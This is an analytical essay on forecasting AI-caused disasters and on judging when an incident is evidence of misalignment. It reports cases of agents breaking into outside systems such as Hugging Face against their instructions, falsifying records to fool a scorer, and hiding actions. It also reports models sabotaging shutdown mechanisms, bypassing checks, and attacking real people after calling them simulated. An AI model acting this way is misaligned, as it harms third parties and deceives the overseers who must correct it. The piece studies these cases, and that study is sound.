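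Real forecasts of very large events are just as sensitive to such judgements. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published probabilities for events that might precede an existential catastrophe. Its three forecasters put biological weapons at 2% to 2.5%, but their estimates for unintentional biological or chemical disasters ranged from 0.8% to 10%.

The invented total for more than 10,000 deaths, 0.1% a year, may also be too low. LEAP asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The 1% is about 0.2% a year, for an event that would kill far more than 10,000 people. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has reason to raise the rates in that column, though the order would change only if some rates rose more than others.

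### When one rate grows faster

Constant rates are a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. If the rates change, the chance that kind i comes first is an integral over time:

P(i first) = ∫ λᵢ(t) S(t) dt

Here S(t) is the chance that no disaster of any kind has happened by time t, which equals e raised to the power of minus the total hazard accumulated by then. In words, the formula multiplies the rate for kind i at each moment by the chance that nothing has happened yet, then adds up the results.

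Suppose the rate for runaway agents starts at 0.2% a year and doubles every year until it reaches 3.2% in the fifth year, then stays there. The other rates stay as they are in the table. Runaway agents would overtake cyberattacks in the fourth year, when their rate reaches 1.6%.

| Period covered by the forecast | Cyberattack comes first | Agents come first |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 3.4% | 1.3% |
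| Five years | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| No time limit | 21% | 48% |

With these rates, a cyberattack is more likely than runaway agents to be the first disaster if one happens in the next three years, but runaway agents are more likely to come first if there is no deadline. Most of the agents' 48% chance of coming first comes from the later years, which matter because there is an 81% chance that no disaster happens in the first five.

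Growth in one rate matters much less if another is already very high. Bridgewater's estimate of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing cyberattack within a year corresponds to a constant rate of about 41% a year. If cyberattacks had that rate, there would be a 72% chance of some disaster before the agents' fourth year.

LEAP's medians imply much slower growth. If half of the 62% falls before the end of 2035, the total rate rises from about 3% a year to 5% between 2032 and 2035, then drops to about 4%. But this total covers all kinds of disaster, so the rate for one kind could still grow quickly while others shrink.

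Past events are little help in choosing a starting rate for a new danger. In the model that Carpenter and colleagues propose, each kind of catastrophe can become possible at a different time, and analysts estimate its rate by dividing the number of events by the years since then. Ten years without a disaster would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 disasters a year, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of ten quiet years. Agents that can break into companies by themselves have existed for much less than ten years, so the absence of a disaster so far is almost no evidence about their rate.

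### Counting AI's help as a cause

The rates in the table cover only disasters for which AI was necessary. In the RAND question on cyberattacks, AI assistance was enough for an attack to count, and applying that looser rule to every kind of disaster would change the order. Armed forces already use AI in choosing targets, so many deadly strikes would qualify. The strikes on Jabalia in October 2023 and Minab in February 2026, less than two and a half years apart, would both arguably have counted.

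A cautious assumption is that the looser rule raises the military rate to only 10% a year and doubles the cyberattack rate to 2.4%. A military disaster would then have a 72% chance of coming first, and a cyberattack would have a 17% chance.

A stricter rule about what counts as an AI-caused disaster can also change which kind is expected first. If Manifold's rule against counting AI used as a research assistant excluded every biological attack with more than 10,000 deaths, a military disaster would have a 60% chance of being the first event of that size.

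### Where the disagreements about rates come from

Cyberattacks and biological attacks usually need somebody who wants to cause them, while accidents, market failures and runaway agents don't. The history of terrorism gives some idea of how often people try to kill on a large scale. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) counts 994 attacks in 40 years that killed at least ten people. In one of its models, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. If that pattern continues for larger attacks, one that kills at least 10,000 people, with any weapon, would happen about once every 640 years, or 0.16% a year. In a fit to the Global Terrorism Database, frequency falls more steeply as deaths rise, which would make such an attack more than ten times rarer.

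The invented biological rate of 0.05% is about a third of that 0.16%. No terrorist has ever killed 10,000 people with a pathogen, so using even this small rate means assuming that AI makes a considerable difference. Someone who expects a biological attack to come first at a low threshold must think either that many more people want to carry one out than have ever tried, or that lack of skill has held back nearly all of them.

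**Deployment.** An accident is more likely when more systems could fail. If 1,000 power stations and hospitals each let AI control something vital, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster per year, the chance of a disaster at any of them is about 1% per year. With 10,000 such sites and equally reliable AI, it would be about 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts rated sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture and manufacturing, as less vulnerable. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance and unsafe use, which supports the concern about hospitals.

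Counting deployed AI systems would predict accidents better than it would predict a market crash or a mistaken military strike. A thousand trading agents can be harmless if they follow different strategies, and a targeting system is most dangerous during a war.

**Physical work and skill.** The same improvement in AI can raise the rate of one kind of disaster far more than that of another. Suppose an attack has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. Then suppose AI raises the chance to 90% for steps done at a computer. If five of the six steps are done at a computer, as in many cyberattacks, the attack succeeds 30% of the time, a 19-fold increase. If only two are, as might be true of a biological attack, it succeeds 5% of the time, a threefold increase.

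Researchers have tested computer work and laboratory work separately in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work and found that novices with AI didn't finish it more often than those without it. Until people with AI also finish the laboratory work more often, success at a computer should change forecasts of biological attacks only a little.

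**Defenders.** Many LEAP respondents who forecast high cybercrime losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human behaviour are hard to change. But the median expert expected faster AI progress to have a moderate effect, forecasting FBI-reported losses in 2031 of $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. Raising the rate for cyberattacks by 52% would take it from 1.2% to 1.8%, and the chance that a cyberattack comes first from 39% to 49%.

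A forecaster can get near Bridgewater's 41% a year only by believing that AI helps with large attacks far more than with ordinary crime. That may be true, since most cybercrime is fraud and theft, while a self-spreading worm needs rarer skills. But rising crime figures can't establish it.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study expected practical countermeasures to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks more than most other risks. This is weak evidence that defenders can catch up, because the highest risks had the most room to fall.

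Researchers can use small events to estimate how often large ones will occur if both follow the same pattern. Clauset and Woodard (2014) argued in a *Rejoinder* to comments on their terrorism study that the regular distribution of attack sizes may make such estimates possible, even though each attack depends on chance.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied cyber losses. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. The claims didn't show the full economic loss, so the researchers ranked incidents by the number of victims. The four known billion-dollar events of the period were all in the top ten, so the ranking is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for cost.

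Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare. An event 100 times the size of the largest in those five years should therefore be 25 to 49 times as rare as that one. Henderson and colleagues estimate that it would happen about once every 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. That is a chance of about 0.5% a year from all causes, not only AI.

The invented 1.2% is higher, but it also covers attacks that kill 50 people and cause smaller financial losses. A bigger problem is that the claims end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of a break-in. If AI made attacks of every size ten times as frequent, an event of this size would happen about once every 21 years. If AI mainly helped with the largest attacks, the old pattern would no longer hold.

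Frequent small attacks do not by themselves make a disaster likely soon. RAND's background material for its forecasters mentions 4,315 cyber incidents in Ukraine in 2024, and none is known to have killed 50 people. In a 2025 survey, half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. A forecaster who expects a disaster soon should be able to explain why future attacks will do more harm than these.

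Small failures would be more informative for accidents, because nobody chooses how much harm they do. If AI-caused accidents that kill at least 50 people happen at a rate of 0.9% a year, and accidents a tenth of that size are five to ten times as common, one that kills at least five people should happen every 11 to 22 years on average.

### What should change a forecaster's mind

Each of these observations would be surprising enough to justify changing a rate.

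| Disagreement | Observation | Rate that should change |
|---|---|---|
| People who want the harm | Police confirm two AI-assisted releases of a pathogen within five years | Biological attack, up |
| Deployment | Several national grid operators let AI control live equipment without human approval | Accident and runaway agents, up |
| Physical work and skill | In a repeat of the laboratory trial, 25% of novices with AI finish the core tasks and 5% without it do | Biological attack, up |
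| Defenders | Small utilities and hospitals routinely install urgent fixes within 11 days | Cyberattack, down |
| Smaller failures | Two AI-caused accidents in one year each kill at least five people | Accident, up |
| Tail of losses | One AI-enabled cyberattack costs more than $50 billion | Cyberattack, up, especially at high thresholds |

Two releases within five years would be stronger evidence than a grid operator's decision to trust AI. Righetti's figures imply about one release every 20 years with the assumed AI help, and at that rate the chance of two in five years would be less than 3%. The grid operator's decision would only create more opportunities for an accident, and the equipment might prove very reliable.

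Years without a disaster are also evidence, but that evidence builds slowly. A year without a major cyberattack is about 1.5 times as likely if the annual rate is 1.2% as it is if the rate is Bridgewater's 41%. After three such years the ratio would be a little over three, enough to cast doubt on the higher rate but not to rule it out.

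## When a disaster is evidence of misalignment

Misalignment here means that leading AI systems competently pursue aims their developers and operators did not intend, often enough to cause serious harm in ordinary use. The strength of a disaster as evidence for this hypothesis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the disaster was if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio doesn't depend on the death toll, so a disaster can kill a great many people and provide almost no evidence about the aims of AI systems. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it is better evidence about misalignment than an epidemic started by a terrorist with a chatbot would be.

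### How far one event should move a belief

Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 20% chance before the disaster. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability. The chances in the table are invented, and each is the chance of seeing at least one such event within five years.

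| Event | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to make and release a pathogen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 20% |
| A control system fails and nobody can establish why | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 25% |
| An agent breaks a clear prohibition and hides it | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |
| An agent does the same after its developer reduced its safeguards | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 33% |

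The biological attack is not evidence for or against misalignment, because a person chose its aim. The control system failure is weak evidence, because broken sensors and bad code cause many such failures anyway, and misalignment would add only a few. An agent breaking a clear rule and covering its tracks is the strongest evidence of the three, because agents seldom do this by mistake.

A system with no general tendency towards this conduct is much more likely to show it when safeguards are reduced. This weakens the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for that test. The 33% assumes that reducing the safeguards raises only the chance in the "false" column. If it also doubled the chance for a system that has the tendency, to 0.60, the belief would rise to 50%.

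The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. Someone who began with a 2% belief in misalignment would reach only about 17% after the incident with the agent that hid its actions. If such an event would be strong evidence of misalignment, its absence must be some evidence against it. Five years without one would lower a 20% belief to about 15%.

Two independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the belief from 20% to 96%, but events are often less independent than they look. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but many were copies of one model reading the same message board, so they should count as much closer to one event than to hundreds.

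### Five tests

Investigators can estimate the ratio for a real disaster by asking five questions:

1. Did the AI system's own action cause the harm?
2. Did the action go against its instructions and the stated intentions of its developer and operator?
3. Can error or missing information explain it?
4. Did the system persist when something should have stopped it, or conceal what it had done?
5. Does the behaviour recur when investigators replay the situation?

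If a person chose every harmful step, the ratio is close to 1 and the other questions hardly matter.

When judging whether a disaster is evidence of misalignment, only instructions that existed before the harm should count. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards, which turns misalignment into a catch-all explanation for failure. Harm is an unreliable sign of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause it by accident and a misaligned one may cause none.

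Vague instructions weaken the evidence of misalignment even when the action looks outrageous. In one incident Anthropic disclosed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of a test. The prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called an attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then cited its goal as a reason to continue.

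**Ruling out error.** *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The essay lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found fairly harmless explanations.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models worked on a simple task, and several sometimes sabotaged a mechanism that would have shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that what looked like self-preservation was a misguided attempt to finish the task. The resistance stopped when the researchers made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown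 came first.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched for real cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, and instructed its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. It says that this assumption will become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at understanding complex tasks.

Claude Mythos 5 is a difficult case. During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, it attacked the maintainer of a public software project and wrote that the maintainer, a real person, was simulated. If it honestly believed that, the attack was a mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was real and had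 nothing to do with the test.

With more clarifications, the model more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

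Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as such. Anthropic had first called its incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they thought their targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements.

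This falls between an honest mistake and a knowing violation. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Stopping once the facts are undeniable is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than continuing would be.

Persistence alone is ambiguous evidence of misalignment, since developers train agents to keep going. Concealment is much harder to explain as confusion, because a system that thinks it is doing what its users want has little reason to hide its actions. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal evidence in its incidents, but Greenblatt and the other outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents working on ways to falsify their own records. The agents were trying to deceive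 an automated scorer, which is less worrying than a plan to deceive their developer. However, false records could also have misled the people reviewing the attack, who would have read some of the same ones.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking that shows how investigators can look for concealment. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library, but errors already in the library blocked its work. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers then let it choose how broad a review its work would get. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. The researchers concluded that the model took shortcuts to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They cautioned that the model might have suspected it was being tested.

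One bad run could be a fluke, so investigators need to replay the situation and see whether the behavior recurs. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises with different details, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs. Six of the eight models they tested did so at least occasionally. A fluke or a problem specific to one company is therefore a poor explanation.

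Replays can also show that a model's behaviour was less reassuring than it first seemed. The unreleased Anthropic model originally stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the company's replays.

Where a replay starts affects the result, though. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time after three more steps of its own work. A replay that begins in the middle of an attack may therefore partly measure the model's tendency to continue what it has started. Models can also recognise a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour in them is a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

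Investigators might be unable to replay a real disaster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that records of an agent's written reasoning and tool use can be essential for finding the cause. Investigators would also need copies of the files the agent worked on, and they couldn't restore a hospital's live network to its state on the day of the disaster. If a small water company kept no such records, its disaster could only be classed as the ambiguous control failure in the table, with a probability of misalignment of about 25%.

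Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5 this way, it found only weak hints that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence is unlikely to convince many people by itself.

### What each kind of disaster would show

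All six kinds of disaster could be evidence of misalignment, and all six could happen without providing any. The examples below are invented.

| Disaster | Strong evidence of misalignment | Almost no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | An agent doing routine maintenance breaks into a power company against a clear prohibition, then deletes the logs | A gang directs a model through each stage of an attack on a hospital network |
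| Accidental failure | A water controller sends operators false readings to avoid alarms, and does so again in replays | An engineer approves an AI-written update that contains a bug |
| Biological attack | An agent running an automated laboratory makes a pathogen nobody asked for and disguises the orders | A person follows a model's advice and releases a known virus |
| Military accident | A weapon system fires after an order to hold, then records a false approval | Software repeats an outdated record, and an officer approves the strike |
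| Financial-market failure | Trading agents secretly coordinate to move prices, against explicit rules, and disguise their orders | Many agents sell at once, each obeying its owner's limit on losses |
| Loss of control | Agents with their normal safeguards escape, resist shutdown and falsify their records | A network fault blocks the stop command, and an agent keeps doing what its operator asked |

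At the invented rates used earlier for LEAP's threshold, there is about an 84% chance that the first disaster is a cyberattack, an accidental failure or a military accident. The typical cases, in which a criminal wants money, a programmer misses a bug or an officer trusts an old record, are all close to the right-hand column. Runaway agents have only a 6% chance of causing the first disaster, though their typical disaster would be much more informative.

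So the kinds of disaster that people most often expect first are mostly those that would provide the least evidence about misalignment. The main exception is a cyberattack that an agent starts by itself. If one in ten of the cyberattacks started this way, the chance that agents caused the first disaster on their own would rise from 6% to only about 10%, and some of those agents would have been running with reduced safeguards.

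Past incidents fit this pattern. Hoffmann identified six ways AI had led to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and the use of a system in an unsuitable setting. Misalignment isn't a separate category. But the study appeared in October 2025, before the agent break-ins, and investigators rarely had the records needed to recognise misalignment.

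### A model that somebody has tricked

Suppose an attacker poses as a vaccine researcher and splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. A model answers them all, and the attacker uses the answers to kill people. When a model complies with a harmful request, Anthropic's researchers want to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded anyway.

If a model helped an attacker with a weapon without recognising the harm, it was poorly protected, but this is barely any evidence of misalignment. A model with exactly the aims its developer intended could be fooled in the same way. If the model's reasoning shows that it identified the weapon and helped anyway, it knowingly broke its developer's rules, which is some evidence that training failed to make it follow them reliably. This is still weaker evidence than the same conduct by an agent acting unprompted,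 because the attacker supplied the aim and the model was doing what a user asked.

An attacker could also strip the safeguards from a downloadable model. The attack would then provide almost no evidence about the aims the developer had given the model, because the attacker had changed it.

### A trading agent that exploits its objective

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats an AI as plainly misaligned if it pursues success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. By that standard, the trading agent that learns to widen price swings for profit is misaligned, because its owner wanted the profit but not the crash.

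The objection is that the agent pursued exactly the aim its owner gave it, and that aim was bad. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash likewise had no hidden aim and was following a careless instruction.

The best way to decide seems to be by looking at what else the owner told the agent. If the firm also told it to obey the rules against market manipulation, and the agent understood them and broke them, that is misalignment. Anthropic reports something close to this in a simulated business, where Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical. A simple learning program that arrives at the same behaviour by trial and error cannot understand that a rule exists. Its behaviour is evidence that people find it hard to specify what they want, which will still matter with more capable systems, but it is only weak evidence about whether those systems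 will disregard wishes they understand.

### From weak systems to much stronger ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a system far weaker than the ones people fear most. They reason that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Developers could then blame the disaster on the system's weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, for example, companies might answer that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

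In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubted that developers could learn enough from such failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. Investigations have become much more thorough since 2025, but Anthropic still couldn't find a definite root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

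Others think we can learn about later systems from early failures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that egregious misalignment in any leading model is evidence of how difficult alignment is, because causes such as badly specified rewards aren't unique to one company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, describes how cheating by AI agents changed over six months. At first, the typical public example was a single agent that altered a test or found an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating. Cotra also doubts that later failures will be as easy to see, because more capable agents could hide them better.

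Much of this disagreement comes from what people already believe about stronger systems. Suppose somebody thinks that much stronger systems have a 60% chance of being misaligned if today's are, and a 30% chance if today's aren't. If new evidence raises their estimate that today's systems are misaligned from 20% to 71%, their estimate for the stronger systems rises from 36% to 51%. Someone who is already almost sure on theoretical grounds, and puts those two chances at 95% and 90%, would move only from 91% to 94% on the same evidence.

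The same behaviour can also have different causes at different levels of ability. *Model Incrimination* found that reward hacking was strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones, so a weak model's cheating may be a poor guide to why a strong one would cheat. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned and acted, which suggests that advanced systems will more often fail erratically than pursue a stable unintended goal. But according to Anthropic's summary, the study tested models from the summer of 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. Its finding may not hold for newer agents, such as those that pursued their attack for days in July 2026.

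In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated exercises, more capable models at first attacked outsiders more often. The attack rate rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, and from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. It then fell to 1% or less for Anthropic's later models. Better training may explain the fall, but those models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment.

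The reasons models gave for stopping may better predict what their successors will do. Claude Opus 5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome, such as being unable to open an account.

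## The dispute over what the 2026 agent break-ins showed

Few people dispute that AI agents attacked Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to Fortune (2026), it later also called its agents' takeover of a German wiki misalignment. People disagree about why the agents behaved this way and whether other AI systems would do the same.

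### Competing explanations

Nate Soares said that people had to treat the attack as a warning shot "to not make them smarter", which would probably require global collaboration (ABC News). On this view, the attack was an early and fairly harmless sign of what more capable systems will do.

Critics of the industry blame the companies' security for many of the incidents, and they can point out that the danger was foreseeable. The Stack reported that on 1 July, a week before the agents escaped, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take over the computers they run on. OpenAI has also admitted that it could have responded earlier to some warning signs.

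OpenAI explains this as "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, was more suspicious of the company's motives. He said that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors hear as a story about how powerful they are. But if OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity, it would probably have announced the incidents first, and it didn't. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone knew who was responsible, and Reuters revealed the use of the wiki. Volunteers then kept finding more sites that agents had used (Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026)). The attack also harmed OpenAI, which was still delaying the release of its Astra model in late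 August (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. OpenAI's need for money might explain how it describes an attack, but not why the attack happened.

### What the agents knew

Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) offered a more innocent explanation, that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

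The agents' written reasoning contradicts the first part of Carreira's claim. Their instructions allowed them to solve each task only by exploiting a specific flaw in the target program, and warned that any other method would fail. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators sampled the transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Carreira could still be right that the agents didn't want to cause damage, since someone can knowingly break into a system without wanting to damage it.

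The agents did make one large mistake. They thought the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating, so they wanted to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. This mistake explains why they thought the attack would be useful, but not why they were willing to carry it out.

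Some doubt remains about what the agents were told. OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't judge how clearly the prompt ruled out attacks on other companies. The agents also gave one another assignments. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and some agents may have treated these assignments as legitimate instructions.

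### Whether missing safeguards explain the attack

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking, without the standing instructions it gives models in its products, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Its later experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its products make attacks on outside systems much rarer.

That is a good reason to expect fewer such attacks by the agents that customers use, but a much weaker reason to think the models had the aims OpenAI intended. Switching off a filter doesn't give a model a new aim, and according to Greenblatt and the other investigators, OpenAI hadn't built the research model to misbehave or comply with every request. Training had also rewarded some agents for breaking out of their assigned limits.

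The security explanation is incomplete in a similar way. An engineer who warns that models may attack the computers they run on already expects them to do things nobody asked for. Better containment would protect other companies from such models without changing what the models try to do.

### What the agents hid

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. About 7% falsified part of their records, though only in small tests. Their stated purpose was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

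The investigators found much less evidence of attempts to deceive people, but they did find some. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Only three to six agents considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. One of them reasoned that there was no user to notify, so the test's design partly explains why they told no one. Still, none of the agents looked for another way to report it.

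Evidence of concealment elsewhere is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes agents that tried to erase traces of their activity on Australian government sites. The security firm Asymmetric Security said it couldn't determine whether this was deliberate, although the headline makes it sound so. An agent might delete temporary files because programmers often do.

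### Whether it happened elsewhere

Repeat cases are the strongest evidence against OpenAI's "outlier" explanation. On 19 July, a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the company's software store. This case isn't fully independent, because the model built on the earlier agents' work.

Other cases didn't involve a hacking test. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents looked for weaknesses in websites during routine tasks, and that Australia disclosed unauthorised access to non-public government information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes further findings by Transluce, including activity aimed at the University of New Mexico. Transluce's evidence also suggested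 that agents might still have been active in September, after OpenAI published its report on the causes.

Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in their own tests. The agents' tendency to break rules to finish a task was evidently not an outlier, though the coordinated attack by hundreds of them may have been.

The known cases come mostly from companies' and institutes' own training and tests, so they don't show how often agents cause serious harm in ordinary use. That frequency is the part of the misalignment hypothesis that matters most for predicting a disaster.

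These facts fit two explanations combined: training produced agents that would knowingly break rules to succeed at a task, and poor security let them reach real organisations. Soares therefore has good grounds for calling the attack a real case of misalignment. But his conclusion that companies shouldn't make the models smarter also depends on developers being unable to remove this tendency as fast as the models improve, and the break-ins can't show whether that is true.

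### Whether the attacks changed anyone's mind

An event is a warning shot only if it makes people take larger dangers more seriously, so whether the attack was a warning shot depends partly on how people responded to it.

There is little evidence of a change in public opinion. Two of the year's surveys on AI risk, one by LEAP and one of American national-security practitioners, closed before OpenAI disclosed its role. LEAP could still measure a change by asking its panel the same question again.

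In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena (CyberScoop). They clearly took the attack seriously, but they could have responded the same way if they thought it was purely a security failure.

Many of the people reporters quoted drew conclusions that suited their existing views or work. Soares had already called in 2025 for an end to frontier AI development. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the incident proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires openness and access to AI for every defender (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expected more pressure for testing and containment. They may all be right, but their statements are weak evidence that the attack changed anyone's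 mind.

Anthropic, which came to see alignment problems in its own break-ins after investigating further, is a clearer example of a changed view.

### How other disasters would be explained

A disaster will make people more cautious about advanced AI only if they notice it and find it surprising, and investigators trace it to AI while there is still time to respond. People must then conclude that AI development needs limits, rather than that they need more AI to protect them, and somebody must have a workable proposal ready.

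Yudkowsky and Soares expect a biological attack to fail as a warning when people decide how to respond. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they imagine a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which AI companies might say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now hurry to build better defences against pandemics. Delangue's call for wider access to defensive AI resembles the second half of this reply, even though the attackers he was responding to were a company's own agents.

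The "wrong hands" explanation would be largely correct, because a person would have chosen to kill, but that would not mean AI is safe in the right hands.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a large shock leads to a sensible response. They point out that in August 2025 researchers were still largely free to make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak might have started the COVID-19 pandemic. But governments sometimes react strongly. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months. Investigators had flight recorders, a known manufacturer and an obvious remedy, all of which might be missing in an AI-assisted epidemic.

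A government could also respond to a disaster by doing something it already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the United States, which overthrew Iraq's government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although that government was largely unrelated to them. Similarly, a disaster unrelated to misalignment could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already supported one.

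They also predicted that people would get so used to AI systems trying to escape that each new attempt would barely be news. The subpoena and the delayed release suggest that at least the first serious case drew concern, though people may still pay less attention to later ones.

If officials didn't know who was behind a cyberattack, they would probably look first for a criminal gang or a hostile state. For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack on it, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating. If the attack had hit a power grid during an international crisis, four days would have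 been long enough for a government to blame a rival and retaliate.

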